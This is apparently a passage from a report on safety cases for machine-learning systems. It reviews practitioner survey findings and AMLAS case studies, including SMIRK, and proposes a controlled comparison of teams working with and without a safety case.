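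Seven of the nine said the clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. Three said writing the argument made them think more rigorously. One safety analyst described noticing a gap: "Oh. That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?"

The participants later rated these two benefits 3.86 out of 5 for importance. They rated the use of safety cases for new systems not yet regulated 3.71, and the ease of understanding the diagrams 3.14. These averages are consistent with seven replies, so two people probably did not answer.

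They rated the difficulty of navigating large safety cases as the most important problem, followed by managing change. They said that software changes often alter the safety case but nobody had an effective way to handle this, partly because teams kept the safety case separate from development. They also found it hard to recruit people who could write a convincing argument, and secrecy in their industries left few real examples to learn from. SMIRK's safety case is useful, whatever its faults, because it is open for others to study.

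Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, many of them through personal contacts and safety conferences, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in safety cases. They still put change near the top of their list of problems, and the practitioners in the 2024 study mentioned earlier had a similar complaint. A team that retrains a model every few weeks would face this problem far more often than most of the people in the 2018 interviews.

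### What is missing without a comparison

No second team built the same system under a fixed process in any of the three AMLAS applications, so it is impossible to say how much AMLAS contributed to the findings. Any competent team that tested the wildfire software on pictures of Tokyo would have noticed the false alarms, and a fixed-process standard could have required testing on pictures of cities. The wheel-braking study did compare two approaches, but the same researchers carried out both.

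Readers can discover that SMIRK's team changed a limit from 1% to 3%, or that a figure for the whole United States became a limit for Oregon, because the published papers give both the requirements and the reasons behind them. These mistakes would be very hard to find in a list of completed activities with a pass mark beside each. But the journals' reviewers had the same information and the mistakes still reached print, so recording reasons makes errors easier to find only if somebody checks.

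SMIRK would suit a proper comparison, since anyone can download it and Borg and colleagues suggest using it to study wider operating domains. Researchers could ask several teams to extend it from clear daylight to dusk. Half the teams would receive the full safety case, and the others would receive the same test results with a checklist of activities but no reasons for them. The researchers could plant faults in the old evidence, then count the faults each team found, the tests it repeated unnecessarily and the hours it spent.

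A comparison of teams with and without the safety case would need a fair number of teams, because engineers differ widely in skill. Suppose each group had ten teams, and eight teams with the safety case found a particular fault, compared with five without it. Even if the safety case made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.
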